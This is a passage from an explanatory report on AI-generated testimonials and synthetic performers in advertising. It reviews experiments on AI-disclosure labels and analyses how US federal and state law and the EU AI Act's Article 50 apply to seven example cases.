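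If a human-made ad got 100 clicks and both figures applied to the same campaign, the AI ad would get 119 clicks without a label and about 69 with one, a 42% drop. These are the largest effects in the study, so the drop would probably be smaller in a typical campaign.

Suspicion that an image is AI-generated may also reduce clicks. *AI in disguise* examined display ads from more than 7,000 advertisers, with over 16 billion views and 116 million clicks. Ads with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the AI images did not look like AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so the images that looked AI-generated may have been worse pictures.

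Labels can reduce clicks without protecting buyers. A buyer who skips a labeled shoe ad misses a useful ad if the shoes are good, and avoids a bad purchase only by luck if they would have fallen apart after a month. A label on an AI-made picture of real shoes doesn't help her tell which shoes are good. Labels would protect buyers if AI-made ads were more likely to be for bad products, but the click data cannot show whether they are.

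Labels on social media posts seem to have a weaker effect than labels on ads. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with those posts. That experiment asked about intentions, while the advertising study counted clicks. Shoppers also have less reason to click on an ad they dislike than readers have to follow a news story.

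### A field experiment with car buyers

The best evidence on actual purchases comes from a car-selling website in Asia, where the cars cost about $62,000 on average. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to see different summaries of customer reviews, or no summary, between November 2024 and August 2025. Some summaries listed strengths and weaknesses, and others only strengths. Each type appeared with no label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or an "AI-Generated" label. They presented the results at an FTC conference in March 2026.

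Each group had between 21,000 and 23,000 shoppers. The table gives the results for the unlabelled and AI-labelled versions.

| Summary shown | Dealer appointments | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only, "AI-Generated" | 1,768 | 87 |

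When the summary covered strengths and weaknesses, the AI label increased appointments but cut purchases by nearly half. Choi and colleagues think the label made the whole summary more credible because shoppers assumed that AI had gone through many reviews. The strengths persuaded them to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses put them off buying. The effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits their explanation.

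The summaries that listed only strengths are more like testimonials, which rarely mention weaknesses. For these summaries, the label reduced appointments, but purchases were almost identical (87 and 85). These counts are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they are not evidence that an AI label makes buyers wary of one-sided praise when they are about to spend $62,000.

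A summary differs from a testimonial, and shoppers may welcome AI that condenses hundreds of opinions but object to AI as a source of opinions. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who decided against buying were better off. Some may have avoided an unsuitable car, while others may have given up a good one because a minor weakness sounded serious.

Researchers could measure more directly whether labels protect buyers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue and could then keep it or take $1 instead, which showed whether they valued what they had picked. A similar test with shoe reviews could compare how satisfied buyers are with their purchases when AI-written reviews are labelled and when they are not, but no one seems to have run one.

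### The implied authenticity effect

Labels also affect how people see unlabelled content. If some reviews on a page are marked "AI-generated", a shopper may conclude that people wrote the rest, or that the rest are true. This is called the implied authenticity effect, after the implied truth effect that Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020. When they put fact-checking warnings on some false headlines, people became more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that this effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

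Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the idea for AI labels with 877 German Instagram users. Each user saw six posts with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. The control group saw no labels.

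The labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the two wordings worked equally well. They raised belief in unlabelled images by about 2 points. For real photographs, the increase was clear (2.4 points) and beneficial, because the events did happen. For unlabelled AI images, where an increase would be harmful, it was 1.1 points and not statistically significant.

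*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, on political news posts. Labelling only some of the content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe the posts that carried them, even when the claims were true. People in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment also believed false claims next to human-made images more often when other posts had labels. A rule that requires labels only on AI content could therefore help a seller who hires an actor to pose as a happy customer, by making the unlabelled testimonial seem more authentic.

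However, some evidence suggests that talk of AI fakes can make people suspicious of real content too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfake videos made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos. Adena and colleagues found that people who thought a news image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and to think well of the outlet, even when the photograph was real. General warnings may spread suspicion because people cannot tell which items are fake, whereas a label on a particular item may suggest that someone has checked the others.

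The closest result for testimonials comes from the Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which labelling some profiles did not raise trust in the human-sounding ones. The study was small, with about 50 people in each group.

All the experiments that found the effect used news or political posts, and in most of them participants judged whether an event had happened. People can check news against what they already know but have little to compare a stranger's testimonial with, so a missing label might influence them more on a review page. But shoppers can also use star ratings, purchase badges and other reviews. The effect seems likely to exist for testimonials, but its size is unknown.

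### When only some testimonials have labels

The harm depends on how many AI-made testimonials go unlabelled. Suppose a shoe site has 1,000 testimonials, 300 of them are AI-made, and none of the human-written ones is labelled as AI-made.

AI-made share of unlabelled testimonials = unlabelled AI-made testimonials ÷ all unlabelled testimonials

| Share of AI-made testimonials with a label | Unlabelled AI-made testimonials | All unlabelled testimonials | AI-made share of the unlabelled |
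|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| 10% | 270 | 970 | 27.8% |
| 50% | 150 | 850 | 17.6% |
| 90% | 30 | 730 | 4.1% |
| 99% | 3 | 703 | 0.4% |

If half of AI-made testimonials are labelled, a reader who assumes that no label means a human author is wrong about more than one in six unlabelled testimonials. If 90% are labelled, she is wrong about one in 24. The disclosure rates that researchers have observed in online ads are close to the top row of the table, where she learns almost nothing from a missing label.

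Whether the rule leaves a reader worse off depends on what she believed before. A trusting reader who assumed that people wrote all 1,000 testimonials was wrong about 300 of them. With half of the AI-made ones labelled, she is wrong about 150, so the rule has helped her even though it is badly enforced. A wary reader who knew that 30% were AI-made had no false belief to correct. The rule makes her less accurate if she now treats the 850 unlabelled testimonials as certainly written by people, but she gains if she lowers her estimate of the AI-made share among them to 17.6%.

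Readers probably differ in whether they assume a person wrote a message. Participants in studies by Zhu and Molnar and by Joos and colleagues assumed a human author by default. But among Gallegos and colleagues' participants who saw no label, only 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

It matters more to a shopper whether the customer exists. Suppose that 200 of the 300 AI-made testimonials are polished notes from real runners like Ana, and that sellers invented the customers in the other 100. The runners label 140 of their testimonials, and the sellers label 10 of theirs. Half of the AI-made testimonials now have labels, as in the middle row of the table, but most of the labels are on testimonials from real customers.

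| Group of testimonials | Total | From invented customers | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before labelling | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Labelled | 150 | 10 | 6.7% |
| Unlabelled | 850 | 90 | 10.6% |

A shopper who skips the labelled testimonials raises her chance of reading about an invented customer from 10.0% to 10.6% and misses 140 honest accounts. Skipping them would lower her risk only if sellers labelled at least 16 of their 100 invented testimonials. If sellers labelled 90 and the runners' habits stayed the same, the share of invented customers among the unlabelled testimonials would fall to 1.3%. So the shopper's protection comes mainly from labels applied by dishonest sellers, or by a platform on their behalf, and the labels on Ana's notes add very little.

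## What does United States law require?

Federal advertising law does not require sellers to disclose that AI wrote a testimonial, but it prohibits misleading testimonials, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose computer-generated human figures in their ads, even when everything in the ad is true.

### The general ban on deception

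Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. Leaving out a fact can be deceptive in the same way as stating a false one.

By this test, Ana's silence about the AI in Case 2 is probably not deceptive, because few of her readers would buy different shoes if they knew. Inventing a customer, as in Case 4, is clearly deceptive.

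The Endorsement Guides explain how the FTC applies Section 5 of the FTC Act to endorsements. They are not binding in themselves, so the agency cannot penalise a company merely for departing from them. It has to show that the company's conduct was deceptive under the Act.

Under the Guides, endorsers should disclose material connections, such as a free pair of shoes. But FTC staff warn that reviews by company insiders can violate the Act even with a proper disclosure, because they may raise a product's average star rating and some shoppers look only at the average. Those shoppers would also miss a notice inside an AI-written review, whose stars would still count towards the average.

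Under the Guides, an advertiser that presents someone as an actual consumer should either use actual consumers in both the picture and the sound, or clearly disclose that the people shown are not consumers of the product. This applies to Case 5, where a synthetic performer speaks the words of real customers. Viewers need to learn that the woman on screen isn't a customer. A notice that read only "made with AI" might lead some of them to think that software had edited footage of a real customer.

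### Why the FTC added a rule

Fake reviews were already illegal under Section 5 when the FTC adopted its rule on reviews and testimonials in 2024. The agency wanted the rule largely to make it easier to recover money from violators. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not obtain refunds for consumers under the section of the Act it had been relying on. To get refunds without a rule, the FTC had to use a slower process: win an administrative case, wait for any appeal to end, and then prove in federal court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. When a business breaks a rule, the agency can go straight to federal court for refunds or civil penalties.

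Only four of the 100 commenters on the FTC's proposed rule thought it was unnecessary or unwarranted. One argued that it would not remove many fake reviews because they are hard to trace. The FTC replied that it should not go without a rule just because some offenders are hard to catch. A trade association objected that wanting larger penalties did not justify a rule. The FTC answered that a rule would improve deterrence, but that effect depends on how often the agency brings cases.

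### What counts as a fake or false testimonial

The rule, 16 CFR Part 465, prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. It also prohibits a business from buying such a review, spreading such a testimonial, or obtaining such a review from its staff or their close relatives.

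**The reviewer must exist.** The generated customer in Case 4 does not meet this requirement. One trade association worried that an endorsement by someone who had since died would also fail it, because a dead person "does not exist". The FTC said it did not read the phrase that way.

The endorser must have used or otherwise experienced the product, but she need not have bought it. The FTC accepted that someone who eats a takeaway meal has experienced the food without visiting the restaurant, as long as she doesn't exaggerate that experience. By this standard, a runner who tried on a pair of running shoes in a shop could review their fit, but not how they held up over a month.

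**Her account of what happened must be true.** Case 3 fails this requirement because Ana bought the shoes but never ran the half-marathon that the tool described. The rule does not cover mere opinions, but AI rewriting can easily turn an opinion into a claim about experience. If Ana's notes say that the shoes were fine after a week and the tool changes this to "comfortable from the first run", it makes her opinion warmer and also gives a false account of her first run.

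FTC documents differ slightly on how they separate misrepresented experiences from insincere opinions. The agency's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to companies, describes a misrepresented experience as one where the falsehood concerns whether it "was positive or negative". By that description, a runner who had a miserable month and writes that it went well would seem to have misrepresented her experience, although staff might also call her claim an insincere opinion. A seller who uses the claim in an ad is at risk under either reading, because Section 5 also covers insincere opinions. The distinction matters mainly for civil penalties.

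None of this makes Ana liable. FTC staff say that ordinary consumers cannot violate the rule by what they write in reviews, though influencers who sell testimonials can. If Ana posts the invented heel recovery on the shop's website, the shop is not liable for hosting it, provided it didn't write or buy the review. The FTC also exempts reviews that result from a general request to customers, so the shop could email every recent buyer an offer of a discount for a review and have no duty to check the reviews it receives.

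But if the shop puts Ana's story on its home page, the review becomes a testimonial, and the shop is liable if it knew or should have known that the story was false. The shop also loses the exemption for general requests if it writes only to customers it believes are happy.

A seller using AI could also break other provisions of the rule. A company may not offer a discount on condition that the review is positive, even if it only implies the condition. Staff give the example of a steakhouse that offers a $5 coupon to customers who write about how much they "loved" their visit. A company also may not pass off a website it controls as an independent source of reviews, and AI has made it cheap to fill such a site with articles.

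### What the business has to know

How much the FTC must prove about a company's knowledge depends on what the company did and what remedy the agency seeks.

| What the business did | What the FTC must show about its knowledge |
|---|---|
| Wrote, created or sold the false review or testimonial | Nothing |
| Bought the false review or spread the false testimonial | That it knew or should have known about the falsehood |
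| Obtained the false review from staff or their close relatives | That it knew or should have known about the falsehood |
| Any of these, if the FTC wants civil penalties | That it knew the conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibits it, or that the circumstances fairly imply such knowledge |

Suppose that a shop owner asks an AI tool to build her website, and the tool includes a page of praise from three invented customers. She publishes the site without reading that page. Nobody seems to have tested whether she "created" the testimonials in this sense. If she did, she has broken the rule without knowing it. If she only spread them, she probably should have known they were fake, since she could have seen at a glance that she never had those customers. Civil penalties would be harder to obtain from her than from a seller who deliberately asked the tool for fake testimonials.

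Commenters disagreed about the "should have known" standard. Amazon and a trade association wanted the FTC to prove that a business knew or "consciously avoided" knowing, while Consumer Reports wanted no knowledge requirement at all. The FTC kept its wording. It thought holding a company liable for a testimonial it had no reason to doubt would be unreasonable, but saw no reason to let a company ignore obvious warnings.

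Those warnings include reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, come in a sudden burst or describe the wrong product. The FTC also points to its 2023 case against Google and the radio company iHeartMedia. The FTC alleged that Google had asked radio presenters to record scripted testimonials for a smartphone and had refused to give them the phone when asked.

A company that detects fake reviews suggested unnatural language as a further sign of a fake, and the FTC agreed that it might be one. That sign is much weaker now because readers are bad at recognising AI-written reviews. Facts that a seller can check against its own records are more useful. For example, if a paid reviewer describes running for a month in shoes that arrived yesterday, the seller should have known the review was false, even if the language sounds natural.

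### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC published the rule, and it had risen to $53,088 by the time of the December 2025 letters. Courts decide how to count violations. If a court counted each review separately, a seller who generated 20 customers would face up to:

20 × $53,088 = $1,061,760

Courts can set civil penalties far below the maximum, and must weigh factors such as culpability and ability to pay. The FTC can also seek compensation for injured consumers without proving the higher level of knowledge that civil penalties require. Consumers cannot sue under the rule themselves.

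### What the FTC decided about AI

In a footnote to its explanatory statement for the rule, the FTC writes that AI tools let dishonest sellers produce realistic fake reviews quickly and cheaply, and that "AI-generated reviews are covered by the final rule." The prohibitions themselves do not mention AI, however, and nothing in them would stop Ana from using an AI tool to tidy up a truthful account.

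The FTC's 2023 proposal would have prohibited reviews and testimonials by someone who "does not exist". Two trade associations objected that this would prohibit satirical reviews. The FTC was unsure how many such reviews there were, but it accepted that the wording could also prohibit harmless uses of virtual influencers. It therefore limited the ban to testimonials that materially misrepresent that the speaker exists. An advertiser may use a fictional speaker, as in Case 6, but may not present the character as a real customer.

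In later guidance, FTC staff applied this to AI stock avatars, presenters that advertisers can pick from a library such as TikTok's Symphony Avatars. The rule does not ban them. An avatar's statement in an ad is not a "consumer review", because nobody submitted it to a review page. It may be a testimonial, though, and then the underlying testimonial must be true. Staff add that an avatar could still be deceptive under the FTC Act. Using a celebrity's avatar without permission to praise a product would violate the rule if reasonable viewers thought the celebrity had endorsed the product.

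Staff do not explain what the "underlying testimonial" is when the seller writes the avatar's lines from scratch. If an avatar that viewers would take for a real customer says "I ran in these for a month", the natural reading is that no true testimonial exists and that the ad misrepresents both the speaker and the experience. A line such as "these weigh 240 grams" is not a testimonial and only has to be correct.

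The FTC also rejected commenters' proposals to require proof of purchase, identity checks, or a notice on review sites that some reviews might not be genuine. It considered these outside the scope of a rule about clearly deceptive conduct. The rule therefore does not require a company to mention AI if it does not invent people or falsify anything.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC has used the rule sparingly, and none of the public allegations about reviews in the cases below involves generative AI.

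| Date | Company | Allegations about reviews | Did they involve generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2025 | Growth Cave | Testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for the company | No |
| December 2025 | Ten unnamed companies | Not public | Unknown |
| April 2026 | TruHeight | Reviews by employees, rewards for five-star reviews, comments by bots | Not alleged |
| May 2026 | Premium Home Service | Reviews by staff and relatives, bought reviews, stolen photographs | No |
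| November 2026 | Shein | Misleading customers about the authenticity of reviews | No |

The FTC had accused only one company, Growth Cave, of violating the rule by December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case was mainly about false earnings claims.

The FTC sent the ten warning letters on 22 December 2025 and has not named the recipients. The letters gave companies five business days to describe how they would comply, and stated that the letters were not a formal finding of a violation. The template's only example of misconduct, which could happen with or without AI, is a company that paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, including people who had never used its services.

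TruHeight sold supplements that it claimed would make children and teenagers taller. The FTC alleged that employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews that appeared on the company's website as customer reviews, and that automated accounts with the profiles of apparently real people posted "software-generated comments" on its Facebook and Instagram pages. These comments are the closest any of these cases comes to AI-written testimonials, but the agency didn't say whether the software was a language model or something simpler, such as templates.

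The FTC's final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two owners have to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest. At the maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation, even 2,000 reviews would have come to $106 million. The employees' reviews stayed on the site until at least November 2024, but the FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect only on 21 October that year, so most of the conduct may have come before it. The order bans TruHeight from misrepresenting that a reviewer exists or has used a product, and the company could face penalties up to the same maximum for each new violation.

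Premium Home Service advertised home repairs but employed no technicians, according to the complaint described by Inside Privacy, a blog run by the law firm Covington & Burling. The US Department of Justice and the Illinois attorney general filed the case on 11 May 2026, after a referral from the FTC. They alleged that the company, its employees and their relatives wrote glowing reviews of fake local businesses, bought more, and illustrated reviews with photographs of unconnected real people. A seller can now generate faces instead of stealing photographs, but the reviews would be just as false under the rule. Illinois also sued under its own consumer fraud law, and Minnesota brought a similar case, so state law can apply to fake reviews without a special provision for AI.

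The largest sum came from the fashion retailer Shein, which agreed to pay $100 million (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, Associated Press). The case also covered delivery times and the origin of cotton, so we can't tell how much of the payment relates to reviews. The settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability, and D'Innocenzio does not say whether the FTC relied on the 2024 rule.

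The FTC did bring a case against the writing tool Rytr over AI-generated reviews, but it did so under Section 5 and later set the order aside. AI doesn't come up in the newer cases, but sellers may still be using it. The FTC only has to prove that a reviewer did not exist or never used the product, so it has little reason to investigate whether AI wrote the review. Its case record is therefore a poor guide to how many fake reviews are AI-written.

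### New York's law on synthetic performers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on 11 December 2025, and it took effect 180 days later. Under the act, anyone who produces an ad for a product or service in which they have an interest must conspicuously disclose in the ad if it contains a synthetic performer.

The act's definition of a synthetic performer covers figures made with generative AI or another "software algorithm", so a virtual influencer can qualify even if it is an older kind of computer-generated character. The figure must be intended to look human, which rules out a cartoon tiger. A digital replica of Ana reading her own review doesn't qualify either.

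The duty applies only if the advertiser has actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic. A small shop that buys a stock video without knowing that the runner in it is computer-generated need not disclose anything. This protects advertisers who make honest mistakes, but it also gives them a reason not to ask their suppliers. The FTC's "should have known" standard makes not asking riskier.

The act exempts audio ads and ads that use AI solely to translate a human performer's speech. It also exempts ads for films, television programmes, video games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the ad in a way consistent with the work. It does not penalise publishers or broadcasters that merely carry an ad.

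The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. For the maker of Modern Antidote, the supplement that Melanskia promotes, the first fine equals the revenue from a little over 20 jars. If courts count each ad as a separate violation, a seller running hundreds of videos with different avatars would risk far larger fines.

If New York's act applies to ads like Melanskia's, they need a notice, and including one satisfies the act. Under the FTC Act, the seller would still have to show that the supplement does what the ads claim and that viewers don't come away believing an Amish woman drinks it.

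Because the act does not cover text, a seller could publish AI-written reviews from invented customers without breaking it. The definition does include a "visual performance" by what seems to be a human performer. That clearly covers a generated model posing with the shoes in an ad, but a court would have to decide whether it covers a small generated portrait beside a written review.

### California and the federal challenge to state laws

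California has addressed the problem mainly by regulating the technology, with laws on watermarking and detecting AI content. An older law, in effect since July 2019, applies more directly to sales. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and encourage a purchase. A seller can avoid liability by disclosing the bot.

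For this purpose, a bot is an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated. The accounts that commented on TruHeight's pages might qualify. An avatar's account probably doesn't if a marketing employee chooses and uploads its videos, even though the avatar is also fake.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation of AI. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it from a budget bill. On 11 December, the day Hochul signed New York's act, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order also directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful output.

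An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's act took effect on schedule. The act is also an awkward target for the order because it requires advertisers to add a notice and does not restrict the AI output. However, the order singles out state laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may generally require advertisers to include factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The notice "This person is computer-generated" is certainly factual, but an advertiser could argue that requiring it even in ads that deceive nobody weakens the link to preventing deception.

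### How the law applies to the seven cases

The three sets of rules differ most on Case 5. Using a synthetic performer to read genuine reviews does not break the FTC's rule, because the customers exist and their accounts are true. It might still mislead viewers under the FTC Act if they take the performer for a customer, depending on the product. New York requires a notice regardless of the product.

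The seller in Case 6 openly presents the character as artificial but may still not comply with New York law. The notice has to be in the ad, so a line in the character's social media profile is not enough.

The coach in Case 7 is a seller describing herself, so the rule hardly affects the AI-written parts of her page. If she adds that she has run in the shoes she sells, the claim must be true, and readers must be able to tell that she profits from selling them. If she posted the same praise on an independent review site, she would have to disclose the connection, and "my shop's shoes" could be enough.

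| Case | FTC rule on reviews and testimonials | FTC Act | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's own review | No violation | Ana should disclose any free pair or payment | Does not apply |
| 2. Polished notes | No violation if the tool adds no false experience | Same as Case 1; a seller quoting her must not distort her opinion | Does not apply to text |
| 3. Expanded "five stars" | Ana is not liable; the seller is if it bought the review or advertised with it and should have known it was false | The seller's use of the story in an ad is probably deceptive | Does not apply to text |
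| 4. Generated customer | Violation by the seller | Deceptive | Does not apply to text; a generated picture may need a notice |
| 5. Synthetic performer, real reviews | No violation if the reviews are true | Deceptive if viewers take her for a customer and this matters to them | Notice required |
| 6. Openly artificial character | No violation if viewers understand she is fictional | Not deceptive about who is speaking; product claims must still be true | Notice required in the ad if she looks human |
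| 7. Coach's profile | Mostly outside the rule; any claim to have used the shoes must be true | Invented qualifications or race results are deceptive | Does not apply to text |

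## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom and Asian countries require?

Advertisers in the European Union have to follow two kinds of rules. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires notices or hidden marks on some AI-generated content, even if the content deceives nobody. The EU's older consumer law bans fake reviews, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The United Kingdom relies mainly on consumer law, while China, South Korea and India have recently added labelling rules for AI.

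### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 divides its transparency duties between providers and deployers. A provider supplies an AI system under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses one professionally, as the shoe seller does when it generates a fictional customer. Four of the five duties could apply to a testimonial, all except the one on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

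| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply to an ordinary shoe testimonial? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Only if the AI system itself converses with the shopper |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | Usually, if AI did more than light editing |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Yes for a realistic generated presenter, no for text |
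| Disclose AI text on matters of public interest | Deployer | No, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health |

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, delayed other parts of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm COBALT stresses that it did not delay Article 50. Only providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August got more time, and only for machine-readable marking, which has been mandatory for them since 2 December 2026. Advertisers do not have to label deepfakes they generated before August.

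The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed interpretation of these duties. The Commission approved the content on 20 July. The guidelines were to take effect on formal adoption, once translations were ready, and the Commission had posted the translations on its website by 5 November. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

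Under the guidelines, a business outside the EU is a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will see its AI output, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to meet this condition. The Shanghai company behind Melanskia, the Amish avatar, could therefore have duties under Article 50.

Ana is not a deployer, because the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use. The exclusion would not cover a reviewer who regularly earns commission from the shoes she recommends. A company is also not a deployer if it only commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI.

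### When the AI system talks to the shopper

If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is AI by the time the exchange begins. The European Commission takes interaction to mean a two-way exchange, so this duty doesn't apply to a review on a web page, even if AI wrote all of it. It also doesn't apply when an employee uses an AI tool to draft a reply to a customer, checks it properly and sends it herself.

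The notice requirement applies to a shop's AI assistant that tells a customer "I love these shoes". It would also apply to an avatar's account if an AI system answered the followers' comments. Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have "almost no doubt". A customer-service chatbot whose replies could pass for a person's doesn't qualify.

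AI agents that act on somebody's behalf must also disclose whom they are acting for. If a seller's agent writes to Ana to ask for a review, she should learn that it is software and that the seller sent it. A customer can learn from the notice on a shop's assistant that it has never worn the shop's shoes, but not whether the shop told it to favour a brand. Consumer law has to deal with undisclosed instructions of that kind.

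### Marks that shoppers don't see

Providers must also mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read, and provide a way to detect such content. This is the only Article 50 duty likely to apply to an ordinary written review.

The marking duty does not cover standard editing or changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction, translation and minor stylistic polishing as examples. Rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning needs a mark. If Ana's tool only corrects her spelling in Case 2, her review needs no mark. If the tool turns rough notes into paragraphs, the review probably needs one, and it certainly does if the tool changes "quite good" to "the best shoes I've owned". The expanded "five stars" in Case 3 is new content, so it needs a mark.

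The duty falls on the company that supplies the tool. Ana doesn't have to do anything, and shoppers who read her review see no notice. A suspicious shopper could put the text through a detection tool, which should give an understandable result. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but Article 50 does not require this of a review site that only hosts what customers post.

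### Does an invented presenter count as a deepfake?

A deployer must visibly or audibly disclose a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that people could wrongly take to be genuine or true. A video of Ana saying things she never said is plainly a deepfake. A generated runner who resembles nobody in particular is harder to classify, because it is not clear that she resembles an "existing" person.

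The European Commission says a deepfake need only resemble someone who exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", and it explicitly includes realistic AI-generated avatars and personas. So a synthetic performer in an advertisement counts as a deepfake if viewers could take her for a real person, and the advertiser must say that AI generated her.

Two example videos in the guidelines are close to the testimonials described so far. In one, styled like teleshopping, simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it. In the other, a realistic synthetic influencer tries out a sponsored product. The Commission classifies both as deepfakes that do not qualify for the lighter disclosure rules for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Some advertisements may qualify, but a straightforward product demonstration does not.

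This is a broad reading of "existing", since it excludes little except the impossible, such as dragons or people who fly unaided. An advertiser could argue in court that lawmakers meant only people who can be impersonated. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because the Act is meant to reduce deception as well as impersonation, and an invented customer can deceive shoppers without copying anyone. Even if the Court disagreed, many of these advertisements might still be deepfakes, because the shoe in the video is a real object and a generated scene of someone testing it could mislead viewers about how it performs.

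The test applies regardless of whether the advertiser meant to deceive or an average viewer would be fooled. If children or elderly people are likely to see the video, it may be enough that some of them would take it for real, so Melanskia's followers would not all have to believe she is real.

Some uses of AI in advertising are not deepfakes. The guidelines give the example of talking mice arguing about cheese in a cheese-maker's advertisement, and the cartoon tiger with the sore heel would not be a deepfake either. A picture of a real shoe on a generated beach also needs no label, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the shoe. Many of the files that Resemble AI's detector flagged in Meta's archive would therefore need no notice under Article 50.

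A generated voice can also be a deepfake, whereas New York exempts audio advertisements from its disclosure law. The notice must be clear to people without special tools and reach them no later than their first exposure to the content. A notice buried in terms of use doesn't count, and one at the start of a video isn't enough if viewers are likely to join partway through.

### Does a product review count as public-interest text?

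Deployers must disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets such matters broadly, as subjects relevant to society that merit public debate, including politics, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety. A testimonial about how a running shoe feels after a month concerns none of these subjects. The Commission lists a company's advertisements and product descriptions as examples of text outside this duty, as long as they make no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

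Under that proviso, a seller's AI-written testimonial for shoes might fall outside the duty if it only describes comfort, but could fall within it if it claims the shoes cure heel pain. The fabricated testimonial about eating beetroot for 50 days also makes a health claim. A testimonial from an invented customer who praises a shoe for its recycled plastic might fall within the duty too, because that is a claim about sustainability. The guidelines do not discuss customer testimonials specifically, so a regulator would have to decide when one person's story becomes a matter for public debate.

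Even then, the seller can leave out the notice if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must be substantive and at least include checking the facts. A quick read for spelling or a check by a second AI system does not qualify. A seller who invented the customer cannot honestly meet this condition, because checking the facts would show that the customer does not exist. A seller who confirms a real customer's account can publish it without a label, provided the public can easily find out who is responsible for the text.

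The duty also does not cover the coach's profile in Case 7 if the profile describes her career and approach to training. If it includes a claim that her method prevents knee injuries, she would be wise to check the claim carefully or disclose that she used AI.

### Fines and the Code of Practice

Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower. A small supplement seller with a turnover of €2 million could therefore face at most:

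3% × €2,000,000 = €60,000

A large company with the revenue of Kilo grupė, the Lithuanian company behind the invented doctors, could be fined up to €15 million, since 3% of its €404.3 million revenue is only about €12.1 million. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to them.

Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary and adds no duties to the Act. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026 and found it adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day.

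If a company signs the Code, authorities will focus on whether it follows the Code, and may reduce a fine if it has. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

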